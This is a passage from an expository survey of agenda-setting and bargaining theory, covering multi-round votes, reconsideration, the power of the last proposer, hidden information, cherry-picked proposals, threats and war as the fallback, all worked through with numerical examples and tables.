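| None | 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| One | 40 | 0 | 35 | 25 |
| Two | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Three | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

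With one round, the setter takes the largest share and leaves the other two voters as they were. With three rounds, voters 1 and 2 know that if they refuse, they will get nothing from the two rounds that remain. They therefore lose nothing by letting the setter take voter 3's points as well, and an offer of one point each would give them a reason to vote yes.

Three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than two-thirds of the votes. In general, if there are *n* voters and a proposal needs *q* votes, the setter needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. If eight of nine voters must approve, the setter needs nine rounds. Adding transfers to any other decision has the same effect, so a setter gains from the power to attach money to a bill. The setter can also pass wasteful projects by keeping the benefits and leaving the costs to the voters.

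The argument fails if somebody has a veto. If voter 3 had one, the setter could never reduce that voter's 25 points and would have to stop at 75. If every voter had a veto, the setter would get nothing, because all 100 points already belong to somebody.

The result also depends on whether voters look equally far ahead. The setter gets *w* in three rounds if all the voters are short-sighted, and also if all are far-sighted. But suppose that only voter 1 is short-sighted and the others know it. Voter 1 will refuse to replace *z* with anything, because *z* is its favourite. If voters 2 and 3 also hold out, they will get *y* in the last round, which both prefer to *w*. The setter then gets *y* instead of *w*. Voter 1's short-sightedness protects the other two but leaves voter 1 with its least favourite policy. Ali and colleagues expect the result for partly far-sighted voters to depend on the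 form their foresight takes. This matters in practice because many of the students in the three-round experiments of Agranov and colleagues did not reason that far ahead.

### When there is no last round

Some policies have no final vote. A pension law stays in force until the legislature changes it, and the same government may be able to propose a change at any time. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong 2007, journal version 2011) studies a setter who can always return to a policy after it passes, and finds that this freedom makes the setter weaker.

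In their example, three players divide 10 indivisible units by majority vote. Player 1 is the setter and also votes. The initial division is 3 for player 1, 3 for player 2 and 4 for player 3, or (3, 3, 4). If the setter can make only one offer, it proposes (7, 3, 0), and player 2, who loses nothing, accepts.

If the setter can propose again, player 2 refuses (7, 3, 0). Once that division is in force, player 3 has nothing to lose, so the setter can use player 3's vote to pass (10, 0, 0). Player 2 will therefore accept only a division that also leaves player 3 with at least 3, and the outcome is (4, 3, 3). Player 2 protects player 3's share only because the setter could later win a poorer player 3's vote by offering less.

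This protection disappears if there is a known last round. With exactly two rounds, player 3 knows that rejecting the first offer will lead to (7, 3, 0) in the second round. Player 3 gets nothing either way, so the setter can win player 3's vote in the first round and take all 10.

The four-policy example changes in a similar way if bargaining ends only when the setter stops proposing or loses a vote. If *x* passed, the setter would then propose *w*, which would also pass. Once *y* is in place, voters therefore see a vote for *x* as a vote for *w*. A majority prefers *y* to *w* and would reject *x*, so the setter can move policy from *z* to *y* but no further.

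| Number of rounds | Outcome starting from *z* | Outcome starting from *y* | Setter's share starting from (3, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | *y* | *x* | 7 |
| Two | *x* | *w* | 10 |
| Three | *w* | *w* | 10 |
| No limit | *y* | *y* | 4 |

Ali and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any finite list of policies without ties. Adding rounds never hurts the setter when the number of rounds is fixed, but with no limit the setter never does better than with a single round and can do worse.

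A setter therefore has reason to want a deadline. Starting from *y*, it would like to offer *x* and promise to stop there, but voters have no reason to believe the promise. A deadline makes the promise believable because the setter cannot propose again after the last vote. Ali and colleagues suggest that a setter without a natural deadline might create one by declaring a crisis or by tying the issue to something that already has a deadline, such as raising the government's debt ceiling.

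An uncertain deadline may not be enough. If each round has a small chance of being the last, everyone never knows for certain that the session is about to end, and the setter is in much the same position as with no limit. But voters need not know the deadline from the start. In the division of 100 points, it would be enough for everyone to learn it three rounds in advance.

Which model applies therefore depends on the decision. A budget for a particular year, for example, has to be settled by some date. Diermeier and Fong expect setters to be stronger in decisions that are hard to reverse, such as joining a currency union, than in decisions about taxes and welfare programmes. They also find that reconsideration can make policy more efficient, because voters protect one another by blocking proposals that exploit a few members.

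Their result is less secure than the example suggests. Diermeier and Fong note that it depends critically on the set of policies being finite, as when divisions must be in whole units. In a 2008 draft, they also found other equilibria, in which the setter chooses partners at random and eventually takes almost everything. These equilibria disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to reopen the issue. *Dynamic bargaining and stability with veto players* (2016), by the same two economists, gives the result firmer support in a related model. In that model, all equilibria essentially avoid such random choices, and the description of which policies last holds for any voting rule.

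Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, let several members propose in a fixed order. Bargaining ends when none of them can or will change the current policy. They have in mind bodies such as the European Union's Council of Ministers, which reaches more than 80 per cent of its decisions without a final vote.

The policies that last in this model form what game theorists call a stable set. No winning coalition that includes a proposer strictly prefers one policy in the set to another. For every policy outside the set, some such coalition likes a policy in the set at least as well. In the four-policy example, the set consists of *w* and *y*. The setter will not move away from *w*, and no majority will support moving from *y* to *w*.

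There can be several stable sets, so the right to propose is a weaker guide to who gains. When three members divide a dollar by majority rule and only two can propose, the third can get the whole dollar in equilibrium. If everyone expects any division that gives one of the proposers more than a particular share to be overturned, that proposer cannot profitably ask for more. Anesi and Seidmann also find cases in which a member would be better off without the right to propose.

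### When the proposer changes

Today's agreement can also become the reversion point for someone else's proposal. In *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, Kalandrakis (2004) studied three legislators who divide a new dollar in every period. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and if the proposal fails, the previous period's division applies again.

There is an equilibrium in which, eventually, whoever proposes takes the whole dollar, even though members who will each often be out of power might be expected to settle on equal shares. Suppose that member 1 got everything last time and member 2 now proposes to take everything. Member 3 gets nothing either way and can let the proposal pass. The next proposer can do the same, because there are always two members who got nothing in the last division. In a working paper on committees more generally, Kalandrakis finds that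 the proposer takes everything in every period after the first two, whatever the initial division and however patient the members are.

The average result over many periods may be fair if everyone proposes equally often, but each period's division is as unequal as possible. When policy choices lie on a single line, the same kind of moving reversion point moderates policy. The political scientist David Baron found that policy then converges on the median legislator's ideal point.

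The members of Kalandrakis's committee receive a payment in every period. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) instead models a group that makes only one decision, which different members can revise in turn before it takes effect. The last proposer in this model has nearly dictatorial power.

Their main example is pork-barrel politics, in which each member wants a project that benefits only that member while everyone shares the cost. Suppose there are five members, each project is worth 5 to its owner and costs every member about 1, and no projects have been approved yet. If only one member can propose, that member combines their own project with two others' projects to win a majority. The three owners gain about 2 each, and the other two members lose about 3 each.

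If four or more members propose in turn, the final decision includes only the last proposer's project. The last proposer gains about 4 and each of the others loses about 1, so four of the five members would have been better off if the group had never met.

The explanation again starts from the last round, where the proposer can find a majority for a package that includes its own project and at most two others, whatever the earlier rounds produce. The earlier votes can therefore decide only which other projects survive. At least two members expect to be left out of any such package, so they want it to cost as little as possible. Together with the last proposer, they form a majority for removing everything except the last proposer's project. Giving more members a turn to propose thus concentrates power.

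This result requires only a little knowledge of who will propose and when bargaining will end. Bernheim and colleagues' bound can be applied to a group of 101 members with projects of similar cost, in which no one proposes twice in a row and every order of proposers is equally likely. If members know the last three proposers by the time the first of the three proposes, the bound implies that the last one gets its way with a probability of more than 99 per cent.

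The last proposer loses this power if one policy beats every other in a two-way vote. That policy wins if a majority of the members get a turn to propose, since any of them who prefers it to the expected outcome can propose it. When the options lie on a line, the winning policy is the median voter's ideal point. Having several proposers can remove a setter's advantage on a single issue, such as the size of a budget, but create a new advantage when the group is distributing favours.

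In the earlier theorem of Ali, Bernheim and Fan, the first proposer takes everything. Bargaining in their model ends when a proposal passes, whereas here later proposers can replace a proposal that has passed.

Laboratory evidence does not support predictions this extreme. In Eavey and Miller's committees, setters gained no more from several offers than from one. Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey ran an experiment based on a version of Kalandrakis's game and, according to Diermeier and Fong, found that the right to propose was valuable but far less so than the theory predicts. Proposers changed in their experiment, so it does not test whether a single setter gains from a deadline. A direct test would give the same setter one round, three rounds or no limit, and see whether the setter does best with three.

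## What the setter and the responders do not know

In most of the models so far, the setter knows exactly what each responder will accept. A real setter usually has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it can lose the whole deal. Responders may have to guess too, if they cannot tell how a proposal would affect them.

### Guessing the reservation value

Samuelson (1980) points out in *First-Offer Bargains* that a setter who has to guess must weigh the gain from a successful offer against the chance of success. In the earlier example with a sum of 1 and a hidden reservation value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a setter who gets nothing after a refusal does best by offering 1/2.

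Every responder with a reservation value below 1 could gain from some deal, but those with values above 1/2 refuse this offer. Half of the deals that would have helped both sides therefore fail. These are the less valuable half, so the parties lose only a quarter of the total surplus.

A setter who knew the reservation value would offer exactly that amount and keep 1/2 on average, but one who has to guess earns only 1/4 on average. The responder would gain nothing from an informed setter, but gains 1/8 on average from one who has to guess, because that setter offers more than necessary to everyone with a reservation value below 1/2.

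If the setter gets 0.2 when the offer fails, its best offer falls to 0.4.

| Setter's payoff without a deal | Setter's average gain if it knows the reservation value | Average gain if it has to guess | Agreements if it knows | Agreements if it has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 80% | 40% |

In the opening example of 100 points, A's own fallback had no effect on its offer because A knew what B would accept. A setter who has to guess loses less from a refusal if it has a good fallback, so it offers less and takes a bigger risk of being refused.

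In both rows, hiding the reservation value halves the value of the proposal right and causes half of the worthwhile deals to fail. These proportions depend on how uncertain the setter is. A setter that knew the reservation value was between 0.3 and 0.5 would offer 0.5 and never be refused. Offers also fail for reasons other than hidden information. People refuse offers they consider unfair, and language models sometimes make losing offers even when they know every payoff.

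When the policy lies on a line, the setter can reduce the risk by offering a range. Suppose the reversion point is 0, the setter wants 100, and the responder's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in between. If the setter's loss grows with the square of the distance from 100, its best single proposal is about 67, which a third of responders refuse. It does better by letting the responder pick any policy from 0 to 100. A law that authorises spending "up to 100" does this.

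*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* proves that the setter cannot do better with any other form of bargaining without side payments, either in this case or whenever higher ideal points in this range are less likely than lower ones. Responders then get exactly what they want, even though they cannot make proposals. But if higher ideal points are more likely and the setter cares only about the average policy, it should insist on 100.

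### When the responder cannot judge the proposal

In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga study a responder that may not know whether a proposal is good for it. For example, a head office may not understand a division manager's investment plan well enough to know whether it would help the company or only the division.

In the main example, both parties get 0 at the reversion point, and a policy that gives the setter *x* gives the responder 2 − *x*. Policies with *x* below 2 help both parties, while those above 2 help only the setter. Nature draws policies at random from eight possibilities, and only the setter can see the draws. Small values of *x* are more common than large ones, and about 86 per cent of draws help both parties. The average *x* is 1, so a responder who approved a policy at random would gain 1 on average.

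But the setter chooses deliberately. If the responder could never evaluate a proposal, the setter would always propose the policy with the highest *x*. With eight policies, the highest *x* averages about 2.7, so the responder would lose about 0.7 by approving, and it refuses. Even with four policies, the highest *x* averages slightly more than 2, so the responder still does better to refuse. If the responder could always evaluate the proposal, the setter would offer its favourite among the policies that help both, and the responder would accept.

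Now suppose the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal, and the setter does not know whether it can. In one case, the setter's best policy gives it 3, and its best policy that helps both gives it 1.8. If an uninformed responder always approved, the first policy would pass three-quarters of the time and give the setter 2.25 on average, more than the 1.8 it would get from the second. The setter would therefore propose the first. It would put its own gain ahead of the responder's often enough in other cases that the responder would lose more than it gained by approving blindly.

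An uninformed responder who always refused would also be making a mistake. The setter would then need an informed responder's approval, so it would propose a policy that helps both whenever it had one, and the uninformed responder would do better to approve blindly.

In equilibrium, an uninformed responder approves about 17 per cent of the time. Proposing the policy worth 3 now earns the setter about 0.38, compared with 0.68 for the policy worth 1.8. The setter cherry-picks only when its favourite policy is worth roughly three times as much to it as the best policy that benefits both sides. About 84 per cent of proposals would help both sides, but only 34 per cent pass.

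The setter would do better if it could bind itself to propose only policies that help both, or even if it gave up choosing.

| How the proposal comes about | Setter's average payoff | Responder's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setter chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| The setter commits to mutual gains | 1.47 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| A random draw from the eight policies | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.93 |

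A random draw raises the setter's payoff by about 55 per cent because an uninformed responder no longer has reason to suspect the proposal. The responder also does best under the random draw, since a setter committed to mutual gains still picks the policy that leaves the responder the least. The right to choose the proposal could only help the setter in the earlier single-offer models, but here it hurts the setter unless the setter can show that it has not abused that right.

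Adding more policies makes the problem worse. The setter can then nearly always find a mutually beneficial policy with *x* just below 2, which leaves the responder almost no gain. Even a very small chance of a cherry-picked policy then makes blind approval unattractive. As the number of policies grows, almost every proposal helps both sides, but the approval rate falls towards 25 per cent, the chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal.

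Ali, Mihm and Siga also find that a setter who searches faster can end up worse off. Faster search gives the setter more reason to wait for a lopsided policy, so the responder trusts the setter less. In one case, doubling the speed of the search lowers the setter's payoff by 44 per cent and the responder's by 35 per cent.

Educating the responder helps both parties, up to a point. If the chance of being informed doubles from a quarter to a half, the approval rate and both payoffs double too. The setter's proposals stay the same, but informed responders approve more of them, and uninformed responders can also approve more often without tempting the setter to cherry-pick. Once the chance reaches about two-thirds, uninformed responders always approve, and further education only reduces how often the setter gets cherry-picked policies approved. Woodrow Wilson might therefore have had more success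 with the Treaty of Versailles, which the US Senate rejected, if he had involved senators in writing it.

### When a menu helps

Some rules require a setter to offer several options. In many countries, for example, a nominating body must give whoever appoints a judge more than one candidate. A menu can help even a responder who cannot tell the options apart, because the setter has to include some that are not its favourite.

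Suppose the responder can never evaluate the policies and the setter must offer two. The setter offers the two with the highest *x*, and if the responder accepts, it picks one at random. The average *x* of the two is lower than the highest *x*, so the responder accepts when there are up to six possible policies, compared with three when the setter makes a single proposal.

With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder is informed, offering two options instead of one lowers the approval rate from about 34 to 25 per cent. A setter with a single proposal must choose between pleasing an informed responder and exploiting an uninformed one. With two options, it can try to do both by pairing a mutually beneficial policy with a cherry-picked one that is bad for the responder. An uninformed responder always refuses this menu because it might pick the bad option.

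This menu leaves the setter worse off but the responder slightly better off. The responder gains nothing on average from approving blindly in either case, but when it can evaluate the menu, it nearly always finds a good option. In the example, with very many policies, uninformed responders will accept only a menu that contains at least 37 per cent of them. They may therefore trust a shortlist of three candidates from a long list less than a single candidate.

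The menu here helps an uninformed responder by limiting how selectively the setter can choose. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, the responder knows exactly what it wants, and the menu lets it use that knowledge, which the setter lacks.

### What voters can infer

Voters often know something about a proposal without having read it. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) models a ballot in which voters know the reversion point but not exactly what the setter has proposed. The setter then has no reason to compromise, because voters cannot reward moderation they do not see. In the earlier example, the voter's ideal point is 50, the setter's is 90, and the reversion point is 20. An informed voter would reject anything above 80, so the setter would propose 80. If the voter cannot see the number, the setter proposes 90 and the voter has to decide whether to trust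 the proposal.

Voters can learn something about a proposal from the cost of getting it onto the ballot. Sponsors who qualified initiatives for California's November 1988 ballot spent an average of $755,000 to do so. Nobody would pay that much for a trivial change, so voters can infer that the proposal is some distance from the reversion point. Suppose the reversion point is 50 and the cost is worth paying only for a change of more than 20 points. The proposal must then be below 30 or above 70, and anyone with an ideal point between 40 and 60 should vote no without reading it.

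A trustworthy endorsement can reveal whether a proposal is above or below the reversion point. If the reversion point is 50 and a reliable group signals that the proposal is higher, a voter with an ideal point of 40 knows enough to reject it. A voter with an ideal point of 60 still has to guess, because the proposal could be 65 or 95.

Lupia tested the effect of entry costs in the laboratory, counting how often the result matched what a fully informed majority would have chosen from the available options.

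| What voters could learn | Votes that matched a fully informed vote | Results that matched an informed majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the proposal | 67% | 55% |
| That the setter had paid to propose | 73% | 86% |
| Everything | 95% | 92.5% |

Entry costs improved the results much more than they improved individual votes. One reason may be that some setters chose not to pay, which kept their proposals off the ballot. The reversion point then stayed in place, and this counted as a match by definition. The 40 elections without entry costs had 246 votes, while the 80 with them had only 289, which suggests that many of the 80 never came to a vote.

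The evidence on endorsements comes from an exit poll Lupia conducted in 1988, when Californians voted on five competing insurance reform initiatives. Voters who knew where prominent groups stood but could not answer questions about the details voted much like similar voters who could answer them. The two sets of voters may have differed in ways the poll did not measure, but the result fits the model.

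Both clues help voters choose between the proposal and the reversion point, but voters still don't get the median outcome, because the setter decides what the proposal is.

### When the setter gains by supplying information

A setter can also provide the information, for instance by commissioning a study. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a case in which neither party knows at first which policy would be best for the responder. The setter chooses what a study will reveal, and the responder sees the result before deciding.

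Suppose the decision is how much to change a budget. The reversion point is no change, and the setter wants an increase of 100. The best change for the responder is equally likely to be anything from a cut of 60 to an increase of 100, with an average of 20. If each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its best change, the responder accepts any increase up to twice that average. Without a study, the setter therefore gets an increase of 40.

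The setter does better with a study that reveals only whether the responder's ideal change in the budget is above or below about −33. If it is above, which happens five times out of six, the average ideal change is an increase of 33, and the responder accepts an increase of 67. Otherwise the budget stays the same. The average increase rises from 40 to about 56.

The setter gains from the study because its loss from an unfavorable finding is limited. If the study shows that the responder wants a large cut, the setter gets no change, since nobody else can propose the cut. Without the study, the responder is more cautious about every increase because it might turn out to want a large cut. The responder gains nothing from the study on average, because the setter raises its proposal until the responder is again indifferent between accepting and refusing.

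If the responder is certain to want some increase, information does not help this setter. Good news raises the increase it can get and bad news lowers it by as much on average, so a study only adds risk. In the example, a study helps only if the responder's ideal could be a cut of more than 33. Kim and colleagues conclude that persuasion is most valuable when the two parties are likely to disagree strongly, which is also when the proposal right alone is least valuable.

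The setter must commit to the study and to reporting its result truthfully. If it learned the responder's ideal privately and could say anything, it would always report good news, and the responder would ignore the report. A rule against lying would not fully solve the problem. Whenever the setter learned that the responder's ideal was an increase of 50 or more, it would reveal this to get the full 100. The responder would then treat silence as bad news and would no longer accept 67 without further details.

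### Revising an offer to voters with private information

A setter who does not know what responders want can learn from a refusal and propose again. Responders know this, and may refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one. The economist Ronald Coase described the same problem for a monopolist who sells a durable good. If buyers expect the price to fall, they wait, and the monopolist loses the power to charge a high price.

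*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies this problem with one responder and no limit on the number of offers. Suppose the reversion point is 0, the setter wants 100, and the responder's ideal point is either 40 or 70. Each party's loss is proportional to the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, and delay hardly matters to either. A responder at 40 accepts any offer up to 80. A responder at 70 would accept 100 if the only alternative were 0, but prefers 80. If the setter starts at 100 and is expected to come down to 80 after a refusal, the responder at 70 waits, and the setter gets no more than about 80.

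The setter can avoid this by first proposing slightly less than 40, which a responder at 40 accepts. A responder at 70 refuses, because 100 in the next round is about as good for that responder. The setter learns from the refusal that the responder's ideal point is 70, so it has no reason to propose anything below 100 from then on. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this leapfrogging. Leapfrogging would not work for a seller, because every buyer prefers a lower price.

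If there is a 90 per cent chance that the responder is at 70, leapfrogging gives the setter an average policy of about 94. A single final offer of 100 would give an average of 90, and offers that fall over time give at most about 80. Being able to revise offers can therefore help or hurt the setter, depending on which pattern of offers both parties expect.

*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov 2024) extends the question to committees and finds that even falling offers can work. Suppose a setter wants as large a budget as possible, and voters' ideal budget is 20 if needs are low and 60 if needs are high. Voters have almost perfect information about whether needs are low or high, but the setter has none. Voters accept up to 40 when needs are low and up to 120 when needs are high.

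First suppose that one voter is much better informed than the others, has these preferences and casts the deciding vote. If that voter refuses the first offer, the setter concludes that needs are low and offers 40. When needs are high, the voter will therefore accept a first offer of up to 80, which is as far above its ideal of 60 as 40 is below it. The setter gets 80 when needs are high and 40 when they are low.

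With two equally well-informed voters who both have to agree, the setter can get even more, and it proposes almost 120. If needs are high, both voters would be better off if they refused together, because the setter would then lower its proposal to 40. But if only one refuses, the two votes contradict each other, so the setter learns nothing and makes the same proposal again. Each voter expects the other to vote yes, so refusing would only cause delay, and both accept.

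The table shows the highest average budget the setter can get in each case.

| Chance that needs are high | One final offer | Revised offers, one voter much better informed | Revised offers, two voters equally informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 52 | 64 |
| 80% | 96 | 72 | 104 |

If one voter is much better informed, being able to revise the offer helps the setter when high needs are unlikely, because the setter can try for 80 without giving up 40. When high needs are likely, the setter would do better to commit to a single offer of 120.

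These figures assume nearly perfect information, very patient parties and offers that fall over time. Evdokimov also finds many other equilibria that are worse for the setter. The result for two equally informed voters is particularly fragile because it depends on their being unable to agree to refuse together. Voters who can talk first, like the members of Eavey and Miller's committees, might reach such an agreement. Revising offers also requires a setter who learns from refusals, and Oregon's school boards mostly did not. The first approval ends the bargaining, so this setter cannot build on a proposal that has passed, as a setter with real-time agenda control can.

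Requiring more votes can even help the setter. In the case with one much better-informed voter, that voter accepts 80 because a refusal would lead to 40. If the setter also needs the consent of a second voter, who accepts up to 20 when needs are low and up to 100 or more when they are high, the setter will have to come down to 20 after a refusal. The better-informed voter likes 20 less than 40, so when needs are high it will now accept up to 100, just as it would if the reversion point were worse. The setter gains 20 if needs are high and loses 20 if they are low, so it benefits whenever high needs are more likely.

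## Changing the fallback, and conflict as the fallback

In the models so far, the parties mostly could not change the initial reversion point, because a law, a constitution or an experimenter had fixed it. Private parties and states can often change theirs. A company can buy the only other supplier its customer could turn to, and a government can cut off a neighbour's trade. Whoever writes the default rules into agents' software decides what those agents get if they reach no deal.

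In the opening example, A gained every point that B's fallback lost. A would therefore give up as much as 15 points to reduce that fallback from 20 to 5, and B would give up as much as 15 to prevent it. If each uses 7 points in this struggle, they lose 14 points between them to decide who gets 15. When B's fallback falls, the surplus rises from 80 to 95, but only because having no deal has become worse, and the total to share is still 100 points.

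The one-for-one gain requires that B can block the deal. A setter who needs only some of the votes seeks them from the responders with the lowest reservation values, so slightly lowering a high reservation value may achieve nothing. In the earlier group of five, the setter won two votes by offering 5 and 10 points. Cutting another responder's reservation value from 25 to 15 would not have reduced what the setter had to offer.

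### Threats chosen before bargaining

A can lower B's fallback by doing damage now or by threatening to do it if B refuses. A successful threat does less harm because nobody has to carry it out, but B has to believe it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, pointed out that threats are usually somewhat implausible, since carrying them out also harms the party that makes them.

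Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended bargaining theory to situations where threats matter. Neither party is a setter in his model, which Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe in two stages. First, the two parties independently choose threats, which together determine what each will get without a deal, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Then they receive the payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ that maximize the product (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution.

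When there are 100 points to divide, the rule gives each party its fallback plus half the surplus. The first party therefore gets 50 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so it gains from any threat that would hurt the other party more than it would hurt the first.

Suppose A and B would each get 30 without a deal. A can bind itself to start a boycott if there is no deal, which would reduce A's payoff by 5 and B's by 25. B can likewise bind itself to start a lawsuit, which would reduce B's payoff by 15 and A's by 5.

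| How they divide the 100 points | Division without threats (A, B) | Threat that is worth making | Division with threats (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the only offer | 70, 30 | A's boycott | 95, 5 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 50, 50 | A's boycott | 60, 40 |
| B makes the only offer | 30, 70 | B's lawsuit | 25, 75 |

Under Nash's rule, B does not threaten the lawsuit, because a lawsuit would hurt B more than A. But if B makes the only offer, B's own fallback no longer affects the division, and the threat gains B 5 points. So a sole setter has reason to make threats that would be disastrous to carry out, if it can commit to carrying them out and the responder is sure to give in.

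Nash's model assumes that the parties will carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce study a situation where this is easier to believe. The parties affect each other while they bargain, as two countries do through their trade policies before signing a treaty, so a threat is something a party already does in every period without an agreement. Each party also has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan. As this chance shrinks towards zero, a rational party can secure almost exactly the share Nash predicted by demanding it and carrying out Nash's threat until the other side accepts. Without the stubborn types, many other divisions are possible.

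### Punishing those who vote no

A setter who will make more proposals later can also make voters worse off for voting no, without changing the legal reversion point. In *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, Dahm and Glazer (2015) argue that Romer and Rosenthal underestimated the setter's power by ignoring this. In Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model, the setter has to leave the pivotal voter at least as well off as at the reversion point, whereas Dahm and Glazer's setter can get every voter to approve a proposal that leaves them all worse off than the reversion point would.

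An earlier version of the article, *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (2012), gives an example with 100 legislators and the same setter in two periods. In each period, the setter can propose a $1 million policy funded by a $10,000 tax on each legislator's district. If the proposal fails, nobody pays.

In the second period, the setter gives 51 legislators $10,001 each and keeps $489,949. The 51 gain a dollar each, so the proposal passes. In the first period, the setter proposes to keep the entire million and warns that anyone who votes no will not be among the 51. If the other 99 legislators vote yes, the last one cannot stop the proposal. Voting no would mean a certain loss of $10,000 in the second period, while voting yes gives a 51 per cent chance of being among the 51 and reduces the expected loss to about $4,900. Each legislator faces this choice,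 so all 100 vote for a policy they dislike. The threat is believable because the setter does not care which 51 legislators it pays.

To test whether the example depends on no single vote being decisive, Dahm and Glazer consider three legislators who vote one after another, so that one of them casts a decisive vote. The setter then has to share some of the money in the first period. If the legislators are perfectly patient, the setter keeps half of it, and the vote is still unanimous. The legislators still end up worse off than if they had rejected both proposals.

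A secret ballot may not protect legislators either. If some of them may lose their seats, the setter can threaten to favour newcomers in the second period unless the first vote is unanimous. A unanimity rule in the second period removes this threat because the setter can no longer exclude anyone. The threat also disappears if the first policy stays in force until the setter proposes a change, because a setter who already gets everything will not propose one and so has no later reward to withhold.

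In other equilibria, two of the three legislators vote no and the first proposal fails, so legislators who can coordinate may escape. The historical evidence is mainly anecdotal. For example, when Senator James Buckley tried to delete 44 public works projects, his colleagues rejected all his amendments but cut projects in his home state.

### War as the reversion point

In a dispute between states, the reversion point may be war. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory they can divide. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.6. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.10 and B's by 0.15, whoever wins. On average, A gets 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 from a war and B gets 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25.

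If A makes the only offer, B accepts 0.25 and A keeps 0.75. If B makes it, A accepts 0.50. The right to propose is therefore worth 0.25 to either side, which is the total cost of fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*₁ for A and *c*₂ for B, A gets *p* + *c*₂ as the setter and *p* − *c*₁ as the responder. The difference is *c*₁ + *c*₂, so the right to propose is worth more when war is more destructive.

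| War costs A | War costs B | A's share if A makes the offer | A's share if B makes the offer | Value of the proposal right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

(The value stops rising once a side would accept nothing to avoid war, since nobody can offer less than none of the prize.)

When A is the setter, its share depends on B's war costs, not its own. A therefore gains from weapons that would make war worse for B, and B gains from shelters that would reduce the harm to it, even if war never happens.

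Because there is always a division that both sides prefer to fighting, it is hard to see why rational states would ever go to war. Fearon (1995) posed this puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* and argued that essentially only two mechanisms can solve it. States may have private information, for example about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

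Private information can lead to war through the setter's guessing problem described in the previous section. Suppose A makes the only offer and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that war would cost B 0.15 and a 20 per cent chance that it would cost B 0.05. The least B will accept is 0.25 if its cost is high and 0.35 if its cost is low. Offering 0.35 avoids war and leaves A with 0.65. Offering 0.25 leaves A with 0.75 if B accepts and 0.50 if they fight, or 0.70 on average. A therefore offers 0.25, with a one-in-five chance of war. A low-cost B cannot prevent this by telling A its true cost, because a high-cost B would make the same claim.

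More destructive wars raise the value of proposing, but they can also make the setter more careful. If war cost A 0.40 instead of 0.10, the risky offer would give A only 0.64 on average, so A would offer 0.35.

Commitment problems arise when one side expects to become weaker. Suppose there is a new prize of 1 in each of three years, and a war in any year decides who gets all the remaining prizes. A loses 0.10 by fighting, whoever wins, and its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 after the first year. If A fights immediately, it can expect 0.6 × 3 − 0.10 = 1.70. If A waits and B makes the later offers, A can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.10 = 0.50 from the last two years. Even if B gives up the entire first prize, A's total will be 1.50, so A fights. B would promise A more for the later years, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it had become stronger.

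If A makes the later offers instead, it can expect 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 = 0.75 from them, for a total of up to 1.75, and peace becomes possible. In this example, giving the declining side the right to make future offers can prevent a war, as long as the stronger side cannot take that right away.

### Three parties who can each start a war

Suppose that A, B and C would win a three-way war with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that war would reduce each one's payoff by 0.10. Their average payoffs from war are then 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. If A makes the only offer, A gives B 0.20 and C 0.10 and keeps 0.70. B would keep 0.50 as the setter, and C would keep 0.40. Each setter gets its own war payoff plus 0.30, the sum of the three reductions.

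A formal majority rule makes no difference here, because each party can start a war and therefore has a veto. A could win C's vote with 0.10 and offer B nothing, but B would then start a war and get 0.20.

An alliance can take that veto away. If A and C agree to fight B together, and this lowers B's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.1, B's war payoff falls by 0.20 to zero. A can then leave B out, give C 0.10 and keep 0.90, so A gains the 0.20 that B loses.

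When parties have private information, adding more of them also makes failure more likely. If each responder independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing the setter's offer, a peace that needs two responders to agree fails 19 per cent of the time, and one that needs ten fails 65 per cent.

### When leaving is an empty threat

A party may also be able to leave the negotiations for something else, such as a job with another employer. Economists call this an *outside option*. In a take-it-or-leave-it game, it works like a reversion point because refusing the offer ends the negotiations anyway. If counter-offers are possible, it may have no effect. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) explain why in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*.

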